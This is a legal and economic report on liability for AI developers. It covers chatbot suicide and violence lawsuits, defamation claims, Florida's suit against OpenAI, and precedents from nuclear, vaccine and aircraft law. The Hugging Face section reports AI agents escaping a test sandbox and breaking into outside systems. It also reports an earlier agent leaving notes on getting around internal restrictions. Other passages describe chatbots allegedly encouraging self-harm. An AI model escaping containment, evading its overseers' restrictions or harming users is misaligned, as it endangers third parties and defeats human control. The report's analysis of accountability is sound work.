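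Suppose that releasing a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected harm of $1 billion. If the release is also likely to cause 20 accidents the size of the card printer's, courts could add $50 million in punitive damages for each, and the developer would pay the $1 billion while it was still solvent. Knowing this in advance, the developer might delay the release.

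The calculation is sound, but jurors would have to guess at the inputs. If they thought the chance of catastrophe was 1 in 1,000, the extra award would rise to $500 million per case, and experts disagree about such odds by much more than that. The award could also face a constitutional obstacle. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit, and here most of the award would be for injuries that had not happened. A fee that officials set before release would avoid the constitutional problem, but it would require the kind of expert regulator that liability was supposed to make less necessary.

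Other scholars who favor liability would give it a smaller role for that reason. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law as a way to fill gaps until the government can regulate frontier AI properly. Weil rejects that view, but concedes in *The limits of liability* (2024) that liability alone does not solve public good problems. If one lab pays for a safety technique that every other lab can copy, it avoids some damages, but most of the benefit goes to its competitors and their customers. No lab would spend as much on such research as the public would want, even if it had to pay for every accident its own models caused.

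## How courts are treating claims against AI developers

Companies that want a shield expect courts to make them pay for harm they could not have prevented, while advocates of new liability expect courts to leave many victims uncompensated. Judges have ruled in enough AI cases to test both expectations, though mostly at an early stage. When a company asks a judge to dismiss a suit, the judge must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true and decide whether they would amount to a valid claim. If the suit survives, the plaintiff can collect evidence, but no judge or jury has yet found that the company did anything wrong.

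### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot app Character.AI, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had employed them before they started the company and rehired them in August 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the suit proceed (*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*).

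Garcia alleged that her son started using the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and up. He exchanged romantic and sexual messages with characters based on *Game of Thrones* and wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without one of them. The characters imitated human habits such as stammering, and many insisted they were real people. He withdrew from his family and quit the basketball team. In February 2024, he injured himself moments after a last exchange with the character and died an hour later.

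The defendants argued that product liability did not apply because Character.AI was a service. Florida law had no definition of a product that clearly covered software. Conway let Garcia bring product claims over the app's design, but not over the ideas its characters expressed. The design claims covered the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, users' inability to exclude indecent content and the characters' human mannerisms.

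Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara, called this distinction nonsensical in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, arguing that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. He is right about the human mannerisms, which reach the user only as words. But an age check works the same way whatever the characters talk about, so the distinction is useful for some defects.

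The defendants' other main argument was that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output because users have a right to receive it. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech." (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind a chatbot.) Goldman objected that words strung together are the definition of speech, and expected the issue to return later in the case. He also noted that by relying on listeners' rights, the companies avoided calling themselves publishers, a description that could have hurt them in a libel suit.

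Conway's reasoning on duty may be more useful to other plaintiffs. Under Florida law, a defendant normally has no duty to prevent the suicide of someone who was not in its custody, and Garcia conceded that the companies did not have custody. But Florida also imposes a duty on anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and can control it. Conway found that Garcia had alleged enough to support this duty, because Google's own employees had warned that people might read too much into a chatbot's words.

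Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app, but Conway let Garcia proceed on the theories that Google had supplied a component of the product and substantially helped to integrate it, and that Google had knowingly assisted Character Technologies in distributing a defective product. A component maker is liable only if its part is defective or it substantially took part in integrating it. Conway also wrote that Google would not be a component supplier if Character Technologies had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. The ruling is therefore narrower than Goldman's fear that any company supplying a model for someone else's app could now be strictly liable for whatever the app did.

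A January 7, 2026 court filing showed that Garcia had settled with all the defendants before a jury could consider any of this. ABC 17 News reported that the defendants had also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not immediately available. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) described the agreement as one "in principle". According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case for good cause.

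The settlement does not show that the companies were at fault, and it left Conway's legal conclusions untested. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from the free-speech group FIRE, criticizes her First Amendment analysis as cursory. Other judges may find her ruling persuasive but do not have to follow it.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a California high school student, died by suicide in April 2025 at age 16. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. The amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.* makes seven claims. Four are for defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. The other three are for unfair business practices, wrongful death, and harm Adam suffered before he died.

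The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious Adam's conversations had become, but that ChatGPT kept talking to him because OpenAI had put engagement and session length ahead of safety. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the case would put on trial whether OpenAI rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market to win the AI race.

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI blamed the death on Adam's misuse of ChatGPT (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). ThePrint's *In court, OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame for teen's death* reported that OpenAI called the death a tragedy and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

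That number could help either side. A jury might take it as proof that the safeguards worked and that Adam ignored them. Or it might conclude that a system that detected the danger more than 100 times should have stepped in, for example by ending the conversation or alerting a parent. Both sides are relying on the same chat logs. Weil worries that AI models are too opaque for plaintiffs to prove causation, but this applies less to chatbot suits than to suits over agents, because the family can show jurors every word the chatbot wrote even if nobody can explain why it wrote them.

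But the logs don't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation, with exceptions. OpenAI could also cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which the California Supreme Court held that pastors who counseled a suicidal young man had no duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. The Raines can answer that they accuse OpenAI of making their son's condition worse, whereas the pastors were accused of doing too little. In Garcia's case, the defense could have pointed out that her son's therapist, who did not know about the app, attributed his problems to social media.

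OpenAI's misuse defense would not necessarily defeat the whole claim. California juries normally reduce a plaintiff's damages by the victim's share of the fault, even if that share is more than half. To avoid liability entirely, a company generally has to show that the misuse was unforeseeable and the sole cause of the harm. OpenAI would have difficulty showing that it could not foresee a suicidal teenager talking about suicide with a chatbot it had trained to respond to such conversations.

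On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate twelve suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', in the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Coordination lets one judge make the pretrial rulings for all of them. Murphy paused the cases until a trial judge could take over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Coordination also reduces a legal cost the industry complains about, because OpenAI does not have to argue in several California courts over whether ChatGPT is a product.

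According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs in the twelve cases allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about harming themselves. Those claims are mostly about the chatbot's words, so OpenAI would have a stronger defense than Character.AI did if a California judge adopted Conway's distinction. The claims about session length and the failure to end conversations would fit her reasoning better.

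### Victims who never used the chatbot

A second group of suits involves people hurt by chatbot users. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions for weeks. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg ruled that a similar state suit by the family was not reason enough to dismiss a federal suit against OpenAI. He did not address whether OpenAI was responsible for the deaths. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* gives a fuller account.

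The largest group of suits concerns a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, in which eight people died. Edelson PC, which also represents the Raines, filed seven suits against OpenAI for families in April (Edelson PC, 2026). It filed 30 more on September 2, alleging that ChatGPT induced the attack, according to a Guardian report that the firm reproduces.

These plaintiffs have a harder case than the Raines, because the law rarely makes one person responsible for another's crime. In the best-known exception, *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that when a patient seriously threatens someone, a psychotherapist has to take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. A chatbot company does not have a therapist's relationship with its users, and it cannot have a person read every conversation. *Tarasoff*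 also involved a specific victim, whereas a user planning a massacre may never name anyone. The company's position would be much worse if its staff had identified a user as dangerous and done nothing.

*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal, predicts that the negligence and wrongful death claims will depend on causation and the facts of each case.

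One plaintiff quickly obtained a court order against OpenAI. She sued on April 9, 2026, saying that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before, when it said it first learned of the situation. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep the account blocked and to give her lawyers the man's chat logs. The order was temporary and did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault. A court could still issue such an order if Congress barred only damages, but probably not if the law made AI companies "immune from suit".

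### False statements about people

Defamation plaintiffs have done less well. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025), a list on a legal blog, counted six defamation suits in early November 2025, three against Google and one each against Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

In 2025, a Georgia judge rejected radio host Mark Walters's suit against OpenAI. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it invented an accusation that Walters had embezzled money. The journalist soon realized this was false and did not publish it. The judge found that OpenAI had warned users about errors, that Walters had not shown the company was careless, and that he had suffered no damage.

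Meta settled with the activist Robby Starbuck in August 2025 and made him an adviser on political bias in AI. A Delaware judge allowed his separate suit against Google to continue in July 2026. A federal judge sent the suit over Microsoft's Bing summary to private arbitration because the plaintiff had agreed to Microsoft's terms.

The Georgia ruling doesn't mean that a disclaimer always protects a company. Walters lost partly because the only person who saw the accusation did not believe it. The dentist whom a chatbot falsely accused of insurance fraud would have a stronger case than Walters if several patients believed the answer and left. But chatbots answer in private, and patients who leave rarely explain why, so the dentist might never find out. Libel in a newspaper is much easier to discover and prove because it is public.

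### Florida's suit against OpenAI

On June 1, 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its CEO, Sam Altman, in state court. The complaint, *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026), names five OpenAI entities and brings ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Uthmeier accused the company of concealing serious risks while aggressively marketing ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state wants damages, the surrender of profits, a court order changing OpenAI's conduct and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

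If a court treated each misled customer as a separate violation, misleading a thousand parents could cost OpenAI up to $10 million in penalties. Proving deception may also be easier than proving that a product caused a death, since the state can compare what OpenAI told the public with what its staff knew.

In September, a federal judge in Fort Pierce sent Florida's suit against OpenAI back to state court. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that the judge found no federal jurisdiction over the state's consumer protection claims, although they relied on the violation of a federal law. The judge also held that the claims did not fall under complete preemption, a rare doctrine that turns a state claim into a federal one when Congress has taken over an entire subject. The ruling did not decide whether federal law defeats any of Florida's claims,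 so OpenAI can still argue in state court that it does.

On September 28, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction. According to Lau and colleagues, the state wants to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the suit and the motion as under deliberation.

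This request supports the industry's complaint about a patchwork of state rules better than any of the private suits do. OpenAI cannot develop one model for Florida and another for Ohio, so a single county judge would in effect set conditions on AI development for the whole country. Congress could address this by limiting the power of state courts to halt AI development, while leaving claims for damages alone. Banning suits by injured people would not solve the problem.

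### The break-in at Hugging Face

The suits over chatbots offer little guidance on agents that harm strangers. The clearest real example of such harm is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) recounts that OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when they got out of the test environment, reached the internet and compromised the systems that run Hugging Face's platform. Hugging Face had no part in the test, so it resembles the card printer whose database the bank's agent corrupted.

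It also has a simpler case than the card printer, which has to divide the blame between the developer and the bank. Here OpenAI built the models, ran the test and chose the safeguards, so there was no separate deployer or user. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* suggests that negligence law may fit the incident, because OpenAI deliberately disabled safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) and ran models with offensive abilities in an environment that did not contain them.

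**Duty.** Hugging Face would probably argue that OpenAI created the danger and was the only party able to control it, the same principle Conway applied in Florida. A more ambitious argument would start from *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), in which English judges held a mill owner liable when water from his reservoir flooded a neighbor's mine, although he had not been careless. American courts adopted a similar rule for some dangerous activities, but extending it to software tests would be a considerable step.

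The kind of loss may matter more. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court denied compensation to businesses that lost customers after a gas leak drove residents away, because the leak had not injured anyone at those businesses or damaged their property. Hugging Face could argue that its case is different because the agents entered its own systems. A company that only lost sales while Hugging Face repaired those systems would be much more like the businesses near the leak.

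Only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had reason to expect that they could. Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* cites a Reuters report that in earlier testing an agent had left notes for later versions of itself on getting around OpenAI's internal restrictions. If that is accurate, OpenAI had reason to expect an escape as well as an attack.

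OpenAI's best defense would be that it foresaw the danger and took reasonable precautions that failed. A jury would decide whether the containment was good enough, perhaps by comparing it with what other labs did. This defense gets weaker with each new incident. Lau and colleagues report that by the end of September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside systems, so any lab that runs such a test now knows what can go wrong.

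OpenAI would have a much stronger defense against a hacking charge, because the federal hacking statute requires intent and, as Mondaq points out, no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Prosecutors can normally attribute an employee's intent to the employer, but an AI agent is not an employee or, in law, a person.

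The statute could still apply to a company whose staff learned that an agent was inside someone else's system and let it continue. Nothing in the published timeline suggests that happened here. Lowenstein Sandler reports that OpenAI did not connect the activity to its own test until the weekend of July 18, about ten days after the agents escaped.

Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to the FBI, without knowing who was responsible, when OpenAI told it on July 20. A victim cannot sue until it knows whose agent caused the damage, and Hugging Face learned this from OpenAI's logs. A small business like the card printer might never find out. Representative Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would remove the need to prove that a developer was careless, but it would not help a victim who cannot identify the developer. HSF Kramer notes that a victim's duty to notify people of a breach is unchanged,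 even though the law is less clear about who is responsible for the agent's actions.

OpenAI could try to reduce its share of the fault by arguing that Hugging Face had left a weakness unrepaired. Conway's ruling on Google offers some guidance for cases with a separate deployer, such as the bank. Like a parts maker, the developer would be liable if its model was defective or if its engineers substantially helped to build the bank's agent. If the model was sound and the bank set up the agent carelessly on its own, the developer would have a good argument that only the bank should pay. The main dispute would therefore be whether using stray passwords counts as a defect in the model.

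Delangue's comment suggests that Hugging Face has little interest in suing, and companies that do business with AI labs often have reasons not to sue them. Judges will not answer these questions unless a victim sues over an agent's actions.

### Neither a flood nor adequate redress

Trial judges have generally applied ordinary tort law to AI companies without waiting for Congress. The more specific questions are less settled.

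| Question | What judges have done | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Is a chatbot a product? | Conway said yes for defects in the app's design | Whether other courts agree, and whether harmful words can be a defect |
| Is its output protected speech? | Conway declined to hold that it was at an early stage | Whether the First Amendment bars claims over what a chatbot wrote |
| Does the developer owe a duty? | Conway found enough alleged for a user who was a child | Duties to strangers, particularly for purely financial loss |
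| Did the AI cause the harm? | *Garcia* settled first; the Georgia libel plaintiff could not show damage | How much a user's own choices or illness reduce liability |
| Who pays when several companies are involved? | Conway let claims proceed against a supplier as well as the app maker | How jurors would divide the fault |
| Who answers for an agent that breaks into a computer? | The hacking statute's intent requirement makes charges difficult | Whether negligence law covers the victim's losses |

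The number of suits is growing quickly but is still small. The tracker on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World listed six product liability suits against AI companies on November 2, 2025, and 13 five days later, after plaintiffs filed seven suits against OpenAI in one day. Adding the coordinated California cases and the 2026 suits described above brings the total to roughly 60, of which 37 concern Tumbler Ridge. That count is incomplete, but it is far smaller than the thousands of suits accusing social media companies of harming young users.

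The lawsuits are also covering a wider range of subjects. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits the same month, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

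The companies' fears have some basis, since one shooting produced 37 suits and each will cost OpenAI money to defend even if it wins. But none of the rulings described here ordered an AI developer to pay damages. Most of the defendants are among the richest companies in the world, and Character.AI is the only start-up among the main ones. The closest jury decision, the Los Angeles verdict against Meta and Google over social media, shows that jurors may accept that a product's design harmed a young person's mental health. That is probably one reason AI companies would rather settle.

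Advocates of new liability are right that victims wait a long time. Garcia settled nearly two years after her son died, and the Raines' case was still at a preliminary stage when the court coordinated it, almost ten months after Adam's death. Settlements can compensate the families involved, but the next family must argue the same legal points again. The existing suits are also a poor guide to smaller losses. Lawyers who work for a share of the award will take a case about a dead child, but rarely one about a family that lost $4,000 to a scam run by an AI agent, so litigation trackers will include few cases about small losses.

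## Whether liability makes companies safer or slows innovation

Lawsuits against AI companies are too recent to show whether they have made the companies more careful, but other industries have a longer record. Economists have measured how manufacturers respond to lawsuits, and Congress has limited the liability of nuclear operators and of vaccine, aircraft and gun makers.

### Damages as a price

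Viscusi, in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, explains that a company that must pay damages equal to the harm it causes will count that harm among its own costs, which gives it a reason to sell safer products. It will add precautions until another dollar spent on them would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, defines the best level of care as the one that minimizes *x + p(x)L*, where *x* is the cost of care, *p(x)* is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and *L* is the loss.

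For example, the developer of the bank's agent had good reason to buy the $1 million testing program, because it saved an average of $2.4 million a year. Suppose a second program costs $500,000 and cuts the yearly chance of a $30 million bill from 2 percent to 1 percent. It would save an average of only $300,000 a year, so the developer would turn it down. If $30 million is the whole harm, turning it down is also the right choice for society, because the money could do more good elsewhere.

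The theory assumes that victims sue and collect in full. If only one victim in five learned whose agent had broken in, the $1 million program would save the developer $480,000 instead of $2.4 million, less than its cost. Conversely, if jurors often blamed developers for accidents that no reasonable precaution could have prevented, some developers would withdraw useful products.

### When the harm is larger than the company

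Suppose a company worth $30 billion is about to release a model that has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. Society's expected loss is $10 billion, but the company's own is at most $0.3 billion, because it cannot lose more than it is worth. A $2 billion precaution that halved the risk would reduce society's expected loss by $5 billion but the company's by at most $0.15 billion, so a company that considered only its own money would skip it.

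Lawyers call a defendant that cannot pay "judgment proof". The problem also occurs on a smaller scale. A start-up worth $5 million has little financial reason to prevent a $50 million loss like the card printer's. The largest AI companies could easily pay for such a loss, so ordinary damages should give them a reason to prevent it.

Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Under strict liability, the $30 billion company would pay at most $0.15 billion to halve its risk, because it would still be liable if the accident happened. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing, so it would pay up to $0.3 billion for the precaution if a court would regard it as reasonable care. This favors negligence for the largest risks, although the advantage disappears if jurors cannot tell what reasonable care would have been. The company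 would not spend $2 billion under either rule. Weil proposes punitive damages in smaller cases to get around this limit.

The table shows, in billions of dollars, how other rules would change the company's calculation if insurance premiums equal the expected payout. In the industry fund, nine other companies each promise to pay up to $20 billion after an accident.

| Rule | Company's expected cost | What the precaution saves the company | Most that victims could collect |
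|---|---|---|---|
| No special rule | 0.3 | 0.15 | 30 |
| Damages capped at $10 billion | 0.1 | 0.05 | 10 |
| Compulsory insurance of $100 billion, insurer can check precautions | 1.3 | 0.65 | 130 |
| Compulsory insurance of $100 billion, insurer cannot check | 1.3 | 0.15 | 130 |
| Compulsory insurance of $1 trillion, insurer can check | 10 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Compulsory insurance of $1 trillion, insurer cannot check | 10 | 0 | 1,000 |
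| Industry fund | 0.3 | 0.15 | 210 |

A liability cap weakens an already weak incentive for safety and leaves victims with less compensation. A cap above $30 billion would not affect this company, because it could not pay more than that.

Full insurance is the only rule in the table that would lead the company to buy the precaution, and only if the insurer lowers the premium in return. The company would also have to consider whether a release that costs $10 billion to insure is worth making. But a $1 trillion policy would require roughly the entire capital of American property and casualty insurers, so nobody could sell it.

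Insurance can also weaken a company's incentive to be careful. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that an insurer can easily verify that a company has installed a safety device, but may not be able to tell how well a power company trains its reactor operators. A fully insured company whose insurer cannot see its precautions has no financial reason to take any. An AI developer's insurer could probably check whether a test environment has internet access, but would find it harder to judge the quality of the safety team's work. Shavell adds that minimum asset and insurance requirements may keep companies with few assets out of activities they ought to be allowed to pursue.

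The industry fund pays victims seven times as much as the company could alone, but doesn't improve the company's own incentive to take the precaution. The precaution would save the other nine companies a combined $0.9 billion, however, so they would have reason to inspect each other and expel a reckless member.

Regulators can order a company to take a precaution even if it could not pay for an accident. But a company that follows the rules does not pay for the harm that still happens, so it may release too many risky products. Shavell therefore suggests that a combination of policies would probably work best. That conclusion undercuts both the Trump administration's claim that liability makes safety rules unnecessary and the industry's offer to follow safety rules in exchange for immunity.

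### What happened to research and new products

Liability makes risky products more expensive to sell, but it also creates a market for safer ones. *Managing Medical Device Liability Through Innovation* (2023) cites safety caps on drug containers and syringes with retractable needles. Whether liability increases or reduces innovation overall is therefore an empirical question.

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s, using their spending on product liability insurance to measure legal risk. Liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15 percent at the average level of liability costs, but lowered it at very high levels. The link was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, as one would expect if companies were redesigning their products to avoid lawsuits.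 But the study compared different companies at one time, and companies that invent more may sell riskier products and so pay more for insurance.

In a 2017 study, the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that patents for medical devices fell when states reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits. Doctors who worried less about lawsuits apparently had less interest in new devices that prevent injuries.

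*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) describes a case in which liability did great damage. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, filed for bankruptcy after its implants failed. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and had far more money. Silicone suppliers faced similar suits over breast implants. Suppliers responded by refusing to sell to implant makers, including makers of devices that had caused no trouble.

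Galasso and Luo compared American patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants so that the failed products would not drive the result. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36 percent relative to the others. The decline occurred at companies of every size but was smaller at the six largest. The number of implant operations did not fall significantly, and American companies' patents fell relative to those of foreign companies, which had easier access to foreign suppliers. These findings make the loss of suppliers a more likely cause than patients' fear of implants. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without fully subtracting the value of any injuries avoided.

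In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protects companies that supply raw materials and parts for implants. A supplier loses the protection if it helped design, test or make the implant, or if its material was dangerous or defective. Walter and Richards (1999), in *The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998*, note that Congress excluded the silicone in gel-filled breast implants. Implant patenting recovered within about five years. Galasso and Luo call this evidence illustrative, because device makers had also found new suppliers and promised to cover suppliers' legal costs.

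This is the best evidence for the industry's side, and Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where the same thing could happen. A few large companies supply general-purpose models to many start-ups. If a start-up goes bankrupt after an accident, the victims will sue the model's developer, which may decide that such customers are not worth the risk. A developer might well stop supplying small companies that build therapy chatbots, for instance, but it is much less likely to abandon business customers altogether. DuPont could give up implant makers because they were a tiny part of its sales, but AI developers depend on selling models to businesses.

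DuPont also had less to do with what went wrong than the developer of the bank's agent, which trained the model that searched for passwords. DuPont sold an ordinary plastic that Vitek decided to put in people's jaws. A rule like the 1998 Act would put a developer in roughly the position of a parts maker in the *Garcia* ruling, so the card printer could still sue over a defective model. It would address the problem Galasso and Luo found while protecting developers far less than immunity would.

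Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. During that period, 16 of the companies were involved in 37 mass litigations, which comprised 215,483 individual cases. During a litigation, which typically lasted about seven years, the defendants introduced roughly 40 percent fewer new products in the category at issue. Product introductions recovered soon after the litigation ended. The defendants' product introductions in other categories and their patenting did not fall.

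After they were sued, the companies introduced products with fewer and less severe reported injuries. Lawsuits may not fully explain the improvement, because a company that faces thousands of suits has usually sold an exceptionally bad product, and its next one would probably be better anyway. But the companies also seem to have put more resources into safety technology, as deterrence theory predicts.

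A seven-year, 40 percent slowdown in companion chatbots for teenagers would last until 2033, probably outlasting several generations of models. Whether that would be bad depends on how dangerous the chatbots were. Medical devices also differ from AI because a federal agency reviews them before sale. After *Riegel* blocked most state suits over devices that had passed the strictest review, litigation against those devices declined, and the introduction of new ones no longer slowed. This result supports giving companies liability protection in exchange for testing only if the testing is as demanding as that review. SB 3444 in Illinois required little more than published documents.

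The Food and Drug Administration kept some injury reports out of its public database for 20 years. Galasso and Luo found that whether reports were public significantly affected the likelihood of litigation, so AI companies have reason to expect that public incident reports will bring lawsuits. Keeping a report out of evidence would help them only partly, because a lawyer who reads about an incident can still find the victims and gather other evidence.

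The effect of Section 230 is harder to measure. Congress protected every online service in the country in 1996, just as the web was starting to grow quickly, so researchers have no similar group of unprotected American services to compare. Google and Facebook succeeded under the shield, which may have helped attract investment, but investors might have come anyway.

### Four industries that Congress protected

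| Industry and date of the law | What the law limits | What the industry took on | Who pays victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear operators, 1957 | Total damages for one accident, about $16.3 billion in 2025 | Compulsory insurance, a shared fund, and the loss of most defenses after a severe release | Operators and their insurers |
| Vaccine makers, 1986 | Lawsuits, until the victim has used a federal program, and most claims over side effects afterward | A tax of $0.75 a dose | A fund that the tax pays for |
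| Makers of small aircraft, 1994 | Suits over planes and parts more than 18 years old | Nothing | Other defendants or private insurance, if any |
| Gun makers and dealers, 2005 | Suits over crimes that other people commit with guns | A duty on dealers to supply a lock or similar device with each handgun | The criminal, who usually cannot pay |

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of coverage for nuclear accidents. Each plant site must carry $500 million of insurance, the most that insurers will sell. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 large reactors share the excess, up to about $166 million per reactor. Congress would have to decide whether to pay for damage beyond that total. After a severe release, operators must also give up most of their legal defenses, so victims would not have to prove negligence.

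No accident has yet used up the first layer. The largest, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to payments of about $71 million. But the ceiling is low compared with the worst case. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, has cost the public more than $90 billion, while the limit on payments for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion. Payment would also be slow, because each reactor's owner would owe at most $24.7 million a year.

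The Price-Anderson Act's liability limits were crucial to starting the nuclear industry in the 1950s, according to the Congressional Research Service, and companies still consider them a condition for building new reactors. Critics call the limits a subsidy. The Act's effect on safety is hard to separate from that of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors. The shared fund gives each reactor owner a reason to care about safety at other owners' plants. The industry set up its own inspection body in 1979, but probably more because of the Three Mile Island accident than because of the fund.

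A similar fund could work for AI, because only a few companies train the most advanced models. Ten developers could match the nuclear total by promising $1.63 billion each. The card printer would be fully covered, and the developers would have a reason to watch each other. But $16.3 billion would cover less than 2 percent of the damage from a trillion-dollar catastrophe, so Congress would still need safety rules for the worst cases. It would also have to license developers or find another way to make them join the fund.

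**Vaccines.** In the early 1980s, many parents sued vaccine makers after allegations that the combined vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis caused severe neurological injury (American Action Forum, *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program*). Some makers left the market and others raised prices. By the end of 1985, only one company was still making pertussis vaccine in the United States, according to *The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (NVICP) and Vaccine Manufacturer Liability* (2025), a North Dakota State University handout.

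The 1986 Act requires most injured people to file a claim against the government first. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) explains that they do not have to prove fault, and that the law presumes causation if their injury is on an official list and began within a stated time. The program can pay for medical care, lost earnings, and pain and suffering, and it usually pays the lawyers even if the claim fails. Someone who rejects the result can still sue, but the Act generally bars claims over unavoidable side effects. The Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that this rules out suits over a vaccine's design. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned that nobody would then make sure manufacturers kept improving their designs.

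The vaccine supply recovered. KFF, a health policy research organization, reports in *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026) that the federal compensation program covered 6 vaccines at first and covers 16 now. The economist Amy Finkelstein found that three policies to increase the use of existing vaccines, including the 1986 liability protection, were associated with a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials of new ones. HRSA (2026), the federal agency that helps run the program, reports more than 30,000 claims since 1988 and about $5.6 billion in compensation. Fewer than two claims per million doses led to compensation between 2006 and 2024. That suggests serious injuries are rare, but it cannot show whether vaccine makers would have been more careful if families could have sued over design.

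When manufacturers have immunity, victims depend heavily on the rules of the compensation program. Covid-19 vaccine makers have immunity under the PREP Act, as manufacturers do under the 1986 program, but people injured by Covid-19 vaccines face a higher standard of proof, have no judge and get no help with legal fees. By March 2026, officials had decided 6,827 of their claims and found 95, or 1.4 percent, eligible for payment, according to KFF. The share in the 1986 program is 48 percent.

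The vaccine precedent is weak support for shielding AI developers. Congress limited vaccine makers' liability when a necessary product was about to disappear, whereas lawsuits have not driven any large AI developer out of business. Officials can also list the few known side effects that vaccines cause even when the maker does everything right, but they cannot yet do the same for the varied harms of AI.

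American companies' shipments of small planes fell from nearly 18,000 in 1978 to fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Cessna, which stopped making piston-engine planes in 1986, blamed lawsuits. The General Aviation Revitalization Act bars most suits over a plane or part that is more than 18 years old. Cessna resumed production after the act passed, but the industry's output stayed far below its 1970s level, so lawsuits can explain only part of the decline.

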